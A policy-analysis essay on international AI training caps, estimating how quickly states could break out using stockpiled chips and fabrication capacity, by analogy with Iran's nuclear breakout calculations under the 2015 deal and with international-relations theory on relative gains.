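# Chip stockpiles, fabrication capacity and breakout potential under AI training caps

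## What a training cap limits and what it leaves in place

A training cap is an agreed limit on how much computation a company or state may use to train AI models. Researchers and some company leaders want such limits because they fear that the most capable systems will arrive before anyone knows how to control them. A cap restricts how owners use their AI chips, but it can leave in place the chips themselves, the factories that make them and the data centers that house them.

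Suppose two states sign a cap that gives each the same share of the permitted training, but one owns nine million advanced AI chips and the other owns one million. This ratio is realistic. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American lead over China in AI computing power at about nine to one. While both governments keep to the agreement, neither can train more than the other, and the state with more chips uses the extra ones for other work. Once either decides to break the agreement, how much each can train depends on its chips instead of its quota.

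### Training, inference and how to count them

Training produces a model by using chips to process very large amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. The first stage, pretraining, teaches the model to predict text. Later stages refine it, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process reinforces whatever worked. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Most AI chips can do both training and inference, so a cap on training can leave in place many chips that could still be used to train models.

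Training and inference are hard to separate. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, since the model has to produce thousands of attempts before it can learn from them. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, points out in *How to pace the US frontier* that a company under restrictions could pay an outside firm to generate such attempts, or train on logs of its customers' conversations. Anyone drafting a cap therefore has to decide which inference counts as training.

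Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from FLOPS, the number of operations a machine performs per second. It gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of a first ceiling for training and 10^20 FLOPS as an example of a threshold for a cluster of chips. A cluster at that threshold, running perfectly, would reach the training ceiling in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Real training gets perhaps a third to a half of a chip's theoretical speed, so two to four days is a more realistic estimate.

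Chips differ in performance, so adding them up requires a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single H100, a chip Nvidia has sold since 2022 that performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in the number formats common in training. The 10^20 FLOPS cluster is therefore about 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests the same unit for adding up a company's mixed stock of chips. The unit is only a rough measure of training ability. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that memory speed and the bandwidth between chips also determine how well a cluster can train, so two states with equal totals may differ considerably in their ability to carry out one very large run.

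Preparing a chip for AI training takes several industries. A fabrication plant prints the processor's circuits onto silicon wafers, which takes around three months. Other plants make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. A packaging plant joins processor and memory into one unit. Manufacturers build the units into servers and racks, and an operator installs the racks in a data center with cooling, networking and large amounts of electricity. A shortage at any stage holds up everything after it. A country with plenty of processors will have few working AI chips if it has too little memory, and it cannot use finished chips without power.

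### Four things a cap can limit

The simplest cap limits the compute used in a single training run. It does not limit the number of runs, inference, chip stocks or chip production. A state can train a hundred models just below the cap and use what it learns to make the next one much better. The cap also becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms get more capability from the same compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the cap, guided by tests of model capabilities.

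A cap on a state's total training covers the hundred small runs, since every experiment counts toward the same limit, but it leaves every chip in place. Some current proposals set the limit as a percentage instead of a number of FLOP. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines the cap as a limit on the percentage of compute that goes to research and development on AI capabilities, and Larsen and Dean suggest 15%. A percentage may be fair enough between companies under one government. Between the two states in the example, it would give the state with nine million chips nine times the allowance of the state with one million, while an equal quota would give both the same amount.

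A cap on chips owned limits the stockpile directly. Combined with a working registry of who holds which chips, one of the mechanisms Al Ramiah and colleagues include, it would shrink or remove the gap between the two states. But it leaves factories in place, and a state at its ceiling can go on making chips for export or replacement. If it decides to leave the agreement, it can keep the chips it makes.

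Caps on chip production, by contrast, slow the arrival of new chips but do nothing about those already in place when the agreement is signed, so a nine-to-one ratio stays at nine to one until the old chips wear out. Al Ramiah and colleagues treat production quotas as one part of a package with hardware limits and chip tracking, and say the package is liable to collapse if any part is missing. They took most of the package from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants limits on hardware as well as on training.

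### Latent compute and how fast it converts

A training cap leaves a state with its installed chips, stored chips, chip production, and data-center space and power, which together make up its latent compute. A breakout is the use of latent compute to exceed the cap, openly or in secret. No state has done this, so the conversion times below are rough inferences from how long the same work takes in ordinary business.

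Installed chips can be switched to training fastest, in days if the cluster was built for it. The operator stops serving customers, loads the training software and data, and starts. Larsen and Dean illustrate how little physical change this involves with two example breakdowns of one company's computing. In the first, 64% goes to research on capabilities and 19% to customers. In the second, after the company has cut back, research gets 19% and customers 51%. The chips stay in place, and the company can switch back by rescheduling work. The main obstacle is location, since chips that serve customers may be spread across many smaller sites with low-bandwidth connections. Combining those sites for one large pretraining run could take months. Reinforcement learning is easier than pretraining to run on scattered chips, because separate sites can generate attempts independently.

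Preparation can shorten a training run further. The AI Futures Project considers a complete halt in which companies must use all their computing to serve outside customers, and finds that they would be unable to do frontier training. But it concedes that they might generate training data in advance and that engineers would keep making inference more efficient. A run that began after such a halt would therefore start from a better position than one that began before it.

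Stored chips can be brought into use in weeks to months if racks, cooling and electricity are ready. Otherwise, they have to wait until the building to house them is finished. They are the easiest part of latent compute to hide because they draw no power and give off no heat. An inspector also could not treat every idle chip as evidence of cheating, since some computing is idle for ordinary reasons. In Larsen and Dean's example company, spares, downtime and new racks not yet switched on account for 7% of its computing.

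A wafer started on the day a state decides to break out would probably become part of a working server about half a year later, although half-finished chips already in production would arrive sooner. A new fabrication plant takes years to build and depends on machines that only a few firms can make. New production therefore adds little to a quick breakout. It matters more to a state that expects a long contest after the agreement fails, or one that builds up its stock for years while the agreement holds.

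An empty hall with a live grid connection is no use for training without chips, but a state that also has a warehouse of them can assemble a training cluster within a few months. Without such a hall, the state has to build one, which usually takes a year or more, and much of the wait is for electricity. The breakout time, from the decision to the finished model, therefore depends on which of the chips, space and power a state has ready and in what proportion.

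Governments look at such differences in terms of what international relations scholars call relative gains, meaning what a state gains from an agreement compared with what its rival gains. A government that cares only about its own absolute position would sign any cap that leaves it safer than no cap. In the example, a slower and safer race leaves both states better off, but the state with nine million chips also keeps a much better fallback if the deal collapses. The smaller state could still refuse the cap because it helps the rival more, or because it fears what the rival could do with the difference later.

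### The calls to slow down in 2026

No training cap exists between the United States and China. In the second half of 2026, however, the idea of slowing frontier AI moved from research groups to the heads of AI companies. In July, the AI Futures Project published a plan to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The same month, employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter had nearly 1,400 signatures by mid-September (Leicht and Singer, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, 2026).

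Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, then joined in with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower gains in capability so that work on the risks could keep up. Leaders of several other companies made similar calls. Leicht and Singer report that President Trump showed no interest and that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering". Singer suspects that Beijing's position reflects the state of relations with Washington and could change once Chinese companies see dangerous behavior in their own models. Later in September the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A cap would need a channel like this, though the hotline itself would not limit training.

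In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree to temporary common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, though less than other proposals. Pachocki acknowledged that the limits would miss advances made outside pretraining. They also would not restrict any hardware.

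In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and repeats an earlier recommendation that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Together, these would look a lot like the example at the start, an agreement between two states, one of which has far more chips and intends to keep it that way. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) instead proposes pausing American research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown.

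### Anthropic's delay

The November essay also announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied in January. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

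Anthropic's chips stayed in use while it delayed pretraining its next frontier model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that customers kept their access to the current Claude models, and Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that smaller research projects continued. Anthropic did make a real sacrifice by moving more than 100 technical staff from capability teams to work such as alignment. Still, one commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply finished pretraining one generation and would now use its computing for the later training stages, as it might have done anyway. An outsider cannot tell without seeing how Anthropic allocates its computing, and a government monitoring a rival's data centers under a training cap would have the same difficulty.

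Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. That is about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. The estimate assumes that research and development continue during the wait, so the pretraining run presumably starts in January with better methods than it would have had in November. Gould and Bostock (2026) find something similar in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They use the AI Futures Project's model to test a rule that companies wait before using a new AI model in their own research. The rule delays ASI by about four months, because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

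The exact number of days is unreliable because the forecasts depend on how quickly AI improves at judging which research is worth doing. A variant of the model by ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, has AI outperforming top human experts in June 2027 if that judgment improves at a rate like the AI Futures Project's, but in February 2029 if one kind of judgment improves more slowly. It is easier to believe that the effect is small than to trust its exact value, since the cap halts one activity and leaves related ones unrestricted. A broader limit has a much larger effect in the group's own estimates. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would add a delay of about a year.

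According to ronbodkin, the AI Futures Project's model also assumes that computing power grows at a fixed rate of about 180% a year, regardless of AI progress. At that rate the stock of compute nearly triples in one year and grows almost eightfold in two. A long cap on training might well slow chip purchases, since training is one of the main reasons to buy chips, and ronbodkin defends the fixed rate only for about two years and barring a market crash. But if demand for inference sustained that growth, a state that obeyed a training cap for two years would then have enough latent compute to break it several times faster than when it signed.

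## How breakout time is calculated, for uranium and for chips

In nuclear usage, breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Nuclear negotiators had to estimate it from a stock of equipment long before anyone proposed a training cap. The best-known case is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of 2015, the deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in exchange for relief from sanctions. The calculation for chips has the same form, but the uranium version is easier to check because inspectors had counted the equipment.

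### Enrichment and separative work

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) gives typical levels of under 5% for power reactors, 20% for some research reactors and about 90% for weapons. An enrichment plant turns the uranium into a gas and spins it in centrifuges fast enough to separate the two isotopes. Each centrifuge separates them only slightly, so the gas passes through long chains of centrifuges.

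Engineers measure the work of enriching uranium in separative work units, or SWU. The time a job takes, in years, is the SWU it requires divided by the SWU the plant's centrifuges do in a year.

Most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb comes early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. Enriching the uranium to 3.5% means removing 800 of the other atoms, which leaves seven in 200. Going from there to 90% means removing only about 192 more. (These figures ignore the uranium-235 lost along the way.) The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*, written from the standpoint of autumn 2015, estimates that one bomb takes about 4,000 SWU starting from natural uranium but only 955 SWU starting from uranium at 3.5%. A country with enough reactor-grade uranium in store has therefore done about three quarters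 of the work for a bomb.

These figures depend on how much uranium a bomb needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses a "significant quantity" of 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that this is roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out a bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses, and that people often mistake it for the minimum a bomb needs. The Wisconsin Project assumes 16 kg of weapons-grade uranium, the amount in a design that Iraq worked on in the 1980s, and mentions experts who think competent designers could use as little as 7 kg. The amount needed is therefore uncertain by a factor of about three. Inspectors still need a figure because it determines how often they visit. Moore notes that halving the agency's figure for plutonium would mean inspecting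 about twice as often.

### From two or three months to a year

When negotiators settled the outline of the deal in April 2015, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed and about 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. Under the deal, Iran would keep 6,104 centrifuges installed, run 5,060 of them, and hold no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium. The White House expected this to extend the breakout time to at least a year.

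Breakout time can be recalculated from the Wisconsin Project's figures. In 2015, Iran was running about 9,000 centrifuges, each averaging 0.79 SWU a year, for a total of 7,110 SWU a year or 592 a month. Producing one bomb's worth of uranium from its enriched stock required 955 SWU, which would have taken 1.6 months. Under the deal, 5,060 centrifuges produce about 4,000 SWU a year. Without enough enriched uranium to start from, Iran would need about 4,000 SWU for one bomb's worth, which would take 12 months.

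Most of the increase in breakout time came from giving up the uranium stockpile. If Iran had cut its centrifuges to 5,060 but kept its uranium, the breakout time would have risen from 1.6 months to 2.9. If it had given up the uranium but kept all 9,000 centrifuges running, the time would have risen to 6.8 months. Reaching a year required both changes.

This calculation is rough, partly because it ignores the 300 kg that Iran could keep, which on the same assumptions would shorten the year by about two and a half months. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* interprets the official 12 months as including that material, so the government presumably assumed a larger bomb, slower machines or some time lost in starting up. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards,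 assumed 5,000 SWU for a bomb and up to 1 SWU a year per centrifuge. With 5,060 machines this also gives about 12 months, because the bigger bomb offsets the faster machines. The bigger bomb with the slower machines would take 15 months, and the smaller bomb with the faster machines would take nine and a half. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* warns that such estimates vary a lot and often assume the worst case.

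Iran would take roughly 13,000 centrifuges out of service and store them under IAEA monitoring. Critics said Iran would obviously use them in a breakout. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* agrees, but points out that workers have to install, balance and spin up each machine, and that centrifuges break if they rush. In its two fastest years, Iran had installed about 5,000 centrifuges and then 6,000. Iran would therefore need time to prepare the stored machines, and they would not all add to its enrichment capacity from the first day.

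### What the nuclear measure leaves out

The breakout calculation stops at a bomb's worth of uranium gas. Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape a core, assemble the explosives and other parts around it, and fit the result to a missile. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* says this would take several months or longer and would be easier to hide than enrichment. But Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* notes that a state could make the other components on a laboratory scale while it was still enriching uranium.

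When two jobs run in parallel, the slower one determines the total time. In 2015 American intelligence thought that weapon assembly would take Iran about a year, as would enrichment, so the total was about a year. By May 2025, after the deal had broken down, the estimate for enrichment alone was "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service. Public estimates for the weapon work, from 2022 and 2023, still ranged from several months to a year. Estimated breakout time had fallen about fiftyfold, but the estimated time to an actual weapon had fallen much less or not at all.

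More seriously, the one-year estimate left out secret sites. It assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, although the US government long thought it more likely to use hidden ones. The estimate was also for a single bomb, which is an odd goal. The Arms Control Association doubts that any state would risk so much for one untested weapon, and a state that wanted several would need more uranium and more time.

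American officials knew about these gaps. One told the Congressional Research Service that breakout time was useful for setting negotiating goals and for "explaining the deal and selling it politically". Negotiators could pick a period long enough for other countries to respond and then work back to a number of centrifuges.

### The same sum for chips

For AI, FLOP take the place of separative work and chips take the place of centrifuges:

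Breakout time = preparation time + target FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that real training achieves. The uranium calculation already includes the equivalent loss, because the 0.79 SWU figure is what the centrifuges achieved in practice.

This illustrative calculation assumes a target of 10^27 FLOP, chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP per second (about one H100), 40% utilization and no preparation time. A million chips then perform 4 × 10^20 FLOP per second and reach the target in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A state with 111,000 chips, a ninth as many, needs nine times as long, about 260 days or 8.6 months.

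The nine-to-one ratio is Parrack's estimate of the American lead over China, but the totals are much smaller than the nine million and one million chips in the earlier example because no state could use all its chips in one training run. A training run is a long series of steps, each starting from the result of the last, so beyond some point extra chips no longer shorten it. The formula doesn't include this limit, so it gives a time of three days for nine million chips.

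The arithmetic fits estimates of real training runs from outside the companies. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* gives an estimate of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5, based on a guess that OpenAI trained it on 100,000 H100s for three months at 40% utilization.

The Iran negotiators worked backwards from a target breakout time, and the same can be done for chips. If a single run of 10^27 FLOP is to take a full year, a state can have only about 79,000 H100-equivalents and no way of getting more.

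### Adding production

So far the number of chips has stayed fixed during the breakout. Suppose the smaller state also installs 50,000 new chips a month. A chip-month is the work one chip does in a month, which is about 1.05 × 10^21 FLOP at 40% utilization, so the target of 10^27 FLOP takes about 951,000 chip-months.

After t months, the original 111,000 chips have contributed 111,000 × t chip-months. The new ones number 50,000 × t by then, but they arrived at a steady rate and on average have worked for only half the period. They have contributed 25,000 × t² chip-months. The run is finished when

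111,000t + 25,000t² = 951,000

which gives t ≈ 4.3 months, half of the 8.6 months without production. By the end, the new chips have done almost half the work.

Installing the same 50,000 chips a month shortens the run by less than a day for the state with a million chips. If that state installs 450,000 a month, keeping its ninefold lead in production as well, its time falls only from 29 days to between 24 and 25, because the run ends before many new chips can contribute. The stock's contribution grows in proportion to time and production's grows with the square of time, so production matters most to the state with the smaller stock, whose run takes longer. A state that started with no chips but installed 50,000 a month would finish in 6.2 months, well before one that had 111,000 chips and no production.

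Breakout time depends heavily on whether the plants are already running. If the smaller state has kept making chips for civilian use, it gets new ones from the first day. If its plants have been idle and the first chips take six months to arrive, its breakout time is 7.8 months, only slightly shorter than with no production. A rule that let each side keep its factories but not run them would therefore remove most of the benefit of having them in a short breakout.

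The same equation applies to Iran's stored centrifuges. If Iran had reinstalled them at 500 a month, about its pace in 2012–13, the Wisconsin Project's 12-month breakout estimate would have fallen to about eight and a half months. That assumes each reinstalled machine worked normally at once.

Production is also unlikely to stay constant. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, monthly additions rise by about a third over four months, which would shorten the smaller state's run a little further.

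### What moves the answer

The table shows the breakout time in days, with no preparation time, when one assumption at a time changes.

| Assumption | 1,000,000 chips | 111,000 chips | 111,000 chips, plus 50,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP at 40% utilization | 29 | 260 | 132 |
| Target of 5 × 10^26 | 14 | 130 | 81 |
| Target of 10^26 | 3 | 26 | 22 |
| Total of 3 × 10^27, with experiments | 87 | 780 | 264 |
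| Utilization of 20% | 58 | 520 | 206 |

The choice of target affects breakout time the most. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. OpenAI's GPT-6 may have used more. *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026), an article on the Chinese games site 3DM, reports that OpenAI trained it on over 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, each equivalent to roughly two and a half H100s. Running them for three months at 40% utilization would come to about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, though the actual run could have been much shorter or longer. A target of 10^27 FLOP is therefore close to the present frontier.

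But not all frontier models need that much. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). One commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, thinks "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models having used more, and guesses that the run it has delayed until January will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If 10^26 is enough for a forbidden model, the smaller state needs less than four weeks, and production makes little difference.

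An agreement with a limit in FLOP would have to specify the number format. Developers can train in a coarser format called FP8, in which an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second. A run of 10^27 FP8 operations would therefore take about half as long as the first row of the table suggests.

**Experiments and reinforcement learning**, by contrast, lengthen breakout time. The formula covers one successful run, but a developer first tests its methods in many smaller runs and afterwards uses more compute for reinforcement learning. If the total came to three times the target, the smaller state would need more than two years without chip production, but less than nine months with it. The cap determines how much of the extra work a state must do after the breakout begins. A limit on single runs would let it do most of its experiments beforehand, much as a nuclear program could prepare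 its weapon components in a laboratory.

Better algorithms reduce the training compute a state needs to reach a given level of capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, uses an estimate that this requirement falls about threefold each year. It also warns of sudden jumps, since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone brought a sevenfold reduction. After two years at the average rate, the requirement would be a ninth of what it was, and the state with 111,000 chips could meet it in 29 days instead of 260 with no new chips. If its stock also grew at the 180% a year that the AI Futures Project's model assumes, its breakout time would fall to 29 days in little more than one year.

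Progress might well be slower under a cap, since researchers need compute to test ideas. *My picture of the present in AI* lists compute for experiments as one input to better algorithms, and gives a guess of 60% to 80% for algorithms' share of overall AI progress. A cap that covered experiments would therefore slow the fall in the target, while a cap on large runs alone might hardly affect it.

Networking determines how many of its chips a state can use in a training run. Chips constantly exchange updates during pretraining, so if the connections between sites are slow, chips sit idle and utilization drops. At 20% utilization, all the breakout times that assume no new chip production double. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect advances in distributed training to let many data centers act as one, and suggest that clusters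 of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. If so, a state's usable stock would come much closer to its total stock.

Power limits production in particular. In 4.3 months the smaller state adds about 217,000 chips, which would need roughly 300 megawatts, including cooling, if they were H100s. Without spare power and space, the state can't run the new chips, and its breakout time goes back toward 8.6 months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so the smaller state would have to build the data centers, perhaps for inference, before breaking the agreement.

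Finally, preparation time does not shrink with the number of chips. If both states need a month to move workloads and test the system, their breakout times become about 59 and 290 days. The delay doubles the larger state's time but adds only about a tenth to the smaller state's, so the ratio falls from nine to about five. Any fixed delay, including safety tests that a state is unwilling to skip, reduces the advantage of having more chips. For a state with neither chips nor a chip industry, preparation would take up nearly all of the breakout time, and the MIRI draft suggests it could take a decade or more.

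### How far the comparison holds

The most serious difference is in the target, the amount of uranium or computing that a breakout requires. People can argue whether a bomb takes seven kilograms of uranium or 25, but physics sets that range, and it will be the same in ten years. AI has no agreed equivalent. Estimates of the computing needed to train a dangerous model can differ by a factor of ten or more, and any figure negotiators choose will become out of date as algorithms improve. To keep a promise of a one-year breakout time, they would have to recalculate the limit on chips every year, and it would probably fall each time.

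Iran's growing knowledge caused a milder version of this problem. After Iran had worked with advanced centrifuges for some years, State Department officials said that returning to the deal's limits would no longer restore the full year of breakout time, because Iran had learned to run better machines. The Washington Institute fact sheet projected that some models then in development would be ten to twenty times as efficient as the first generation, but that getting them working on a semi-industrial scale would take at least three years. A better training algorithm, by contrast, is software, and a state could use it on the chips it already has.

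Low-enriched uranium has a rough counterpart in models trained to just below the cap. A state could save such a model and continue training it after the breakout, but the head start would be smaller than for uranium. Uranium enriched to 3.5% has had three quarters of the work done, while a model trained with a tenth of the target compute has had a tenth done, or less if the forbidden model must be larger and trained from scratch. A cap well below the danger level would therefore leave most of the work to do, though a cap at half that level would leave only half.

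Civilian and prohibited uses are harder to separate for chips than for centrifuges. Heinonen notes that centrifuges producing isotopes for medicine and industry can return to uranium fairly easily after working with xenon, but that zinc or molybdenum leaves contamination that could hamper the return. Chips have no equivalent problem, so a suitable cluster can switch from serving customers to training within days.

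Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A government that broke a cap could try to requisition chips from cloud companies and other businesses as well as from its AI developers, so the number of chips in the formula should include any it could obtain this way.

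Iran was an unusually favorable case for limiting enrichment, because it needed almost none for civilian use. The Wisconsin Project calculates that fueling Iran's only power reactor would have taken about 100,000 SWU a year, enough for about 25 bombs, but Russia had a contract to supply the fuel. Iran could therefore run only 5,060 centrifuges and still have fuel for its reactor. If it had needed to make its own fuel, it would have needed about 126,500 centrifuges, which would have made a one-year breakout time impossible. AI already has this problem, because inference for paying customers takes far more than the 79,000 chips that could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in one year.

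Chips become less useful with age, unlike highly enriched uranium, which keeps indefinitely, so that a hidden stock is as dangerous after 20 years as on the first day. Chips in use fail, and stored chips fall behind newer ones in speed and energy efficiency. If chip production stopped completely, breakout times would lengthen as the stock wore out, at least until better algorithms made up for the loss. While production continues, replacements arrive faster than old chips fail.

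The two cases differ most after the work is finished. A second bomb requires another bomb's worth of uranium, which is why the Arms Control Association thinks a realistic breakout would take longer than the one-bomb estimate. A finished model is a file, and a state that has trained one can copy it in minutes to every data center it has. Running the copies requires chips, but the ones used for training are free once the run ends, so the larger state would also have far more copies running. But a rival could steal the file and skip the training, so Scher and Thiergart include protecting model weights from theft among the measures governments should start on early.

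## Whether a rival's faster breakout outweighs equal quotas

Equal quotas don't protect two states equally against each other's cheating. In the worked example, a state with a million chips could train the forbidden model in 29 days, while a state with 111,000 would need 260. Some analysts conclude that the smaller state would be foolish to sign. Others consider the same ratio from Washington's perspective and conclude that the United States can safely slow down.

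### Why a state might refuse a deal that benefits it

The pessimists' case dates back to a 1980s debate about whether states can cooperate without a world government to enforce their agreements. One group of scholars argued that they could, provided that each gained from the deal and expected to deal with the other again. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that this group had misunderstood how the lack of such a government affects states. He argued that a state with nobody to protect it has to consider that its partner may later become its enemy. It may therefore turn down a deal that would leave it better off if its partner would gain more.

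Grieco expressed this as a formula. If a state gains V from a deal and its partner gains W, the state values the deal at

U = V − k(W − V)

where k is how much the gap matters to it. Suppose a training cap is worth 10 points to each state because it lowers the risk of losing control of AI, and another 5 to the state with more chips because that state has the better fallback. The smaller state then values the cap at 10 − 5k, so it signs if k is below 2 and refuses if k is above 2. Grieco expected k to be higher between old adversaries than between allies, higher in security than in economic matters, and higher when a state can easily convert its gains into power. A training cap between the United States and China looks bad on all three counts, since civilian chips can switch to training so quickly.

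Nobody can measure k before the negotiations. It can only be inferred afterwards, as low if the state signed and high if it refused. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) does not use k. In its model, states care only about their own absolute gains, but they interact twice. They first decide whether to cooperate, and then either can use what it has gained to attack the other. When the expected losses from fighting are low enough to make attack a real option, a partner's larger gain threatens what the state will have later, and cooperation fails. When those losses are too high, states with the same preferences cooperate and ignore the gap.

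Powell's version is more useful for latent compute because it makes the question one of technology rather than attitudes. The smaller state has good reason to worry about a nine-to-one ratio if whichever state finishes the forbidden model first can use it to coerce or disarm the other. Otherwise, the ratio is similar to many other inequalities that states tolerate.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post that recommends Powell's work, describes a dispute between India and China in which India accepted the status quo. China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted, a relative loss for India regardless of the goodwill that followed. A cap that leaves every chip where it is would also confirm an existing division, and the state with fewer chips could see signing as a concession.

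Duncan Snidal, another political scientist, argued in 1991 that relative gains hinder cooperation most when only two states are involved and each cares about little except its position against the other. With more states, one that loses ground to a partner can gain ground on others, and one that stays out falls behind everyone who joined. The problem therefore shrinks quickly as the number of states grows, but frontier AI is close to the two-state case. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes American and Chinese companies as far ahead of all others in frontier models.

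### Promises that a stronger state can drop

In a 1995 article on why rational states fight costly wars, James Fearon argued that two states may both prefer a peaceful deal and still fail to reach one because one of them will soon be strong enough to demand new terms.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 points. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 points by fighting even if it won, so war is worth 40 to either. Both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 40. Suppose also that one of them will soon have a 90% chance of winning. War will then be worth 80 to it, so it won't settle for less, and the other can hope for 20 at most. The declining state does better by fighting now for 40. The rising state would gladly promise to accept 50 later, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it was stronger.

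A smaller shift would leave room for a deal that beats fighting today. If the rising state's chances of winning rose only to six in ten, war would be worth 50 to it, and it could still leave the other state 50.

Under a training cap, the larger state could sincerely promise to keep its spare chips on civilian work. But a new government or a military crisis might change its mind, leaving the smaller state weeks to respond to a shift in power it had long feared. Instead of signing, the smaller state could go to war, keep racing, or secretly build up its own chips. If it expects a large shift and sees no way to prevent it, it may prefer breaking out early to waiting.

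### Calculating the head start

The size of the problem depends on how long one state would have the forbidden model while the other did not. Suppose the second state starts its own breakout as soon as it learns of the first. Then

Head start = detection lag + rival's breakout time − one's own breakout time

If the stronger state breaks the cap on day 0, it finishes on day 29. With a detection lag of 14 days, its rival finds out on day 14, needs 260 days, and finishes on day 274, which is 245 days (about eight months) after the stronger state.

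If the weaker state breaks out first, it finishes on day 260. The stronger state detects this on day 14 and finishes 217 days earlier, on day 43, so the weaker state would lose the race it started. Equal quotas backed only by the threat of a matching breakout therefore deter the weaker state but leave the stronger one free to break out at any time.

The table shows the head start in days under other assumptions. A negative number means that the state that broke the cap finishes second.

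| Case | Stronger state breaks out first | Weaker state breaks out first |
|---|---|---|
| 29 and 260 days, 14-day lag | 245 | −217 |
| Same, but detection is immediate | 231 | −231 |
| Same, but detection takes 60 days | 291 | −171 |
| Weaker state also installs 50,000 chips a month | 117 | −89 |
| Target of 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^27 | 37 | −9 |
| Both states have a million chips | 14 | 14 |

Better monitoring does little for the weaker state at this ratio. Even if it learned of the breakout immediately, it would finish 231 days behind. It would have to hide its own breakout for 231 of the 260 days to finish at the same time as the stronger state. Chip production helps it much more, since 50,000 new chips a month cut the stronger state's lead by more than half.

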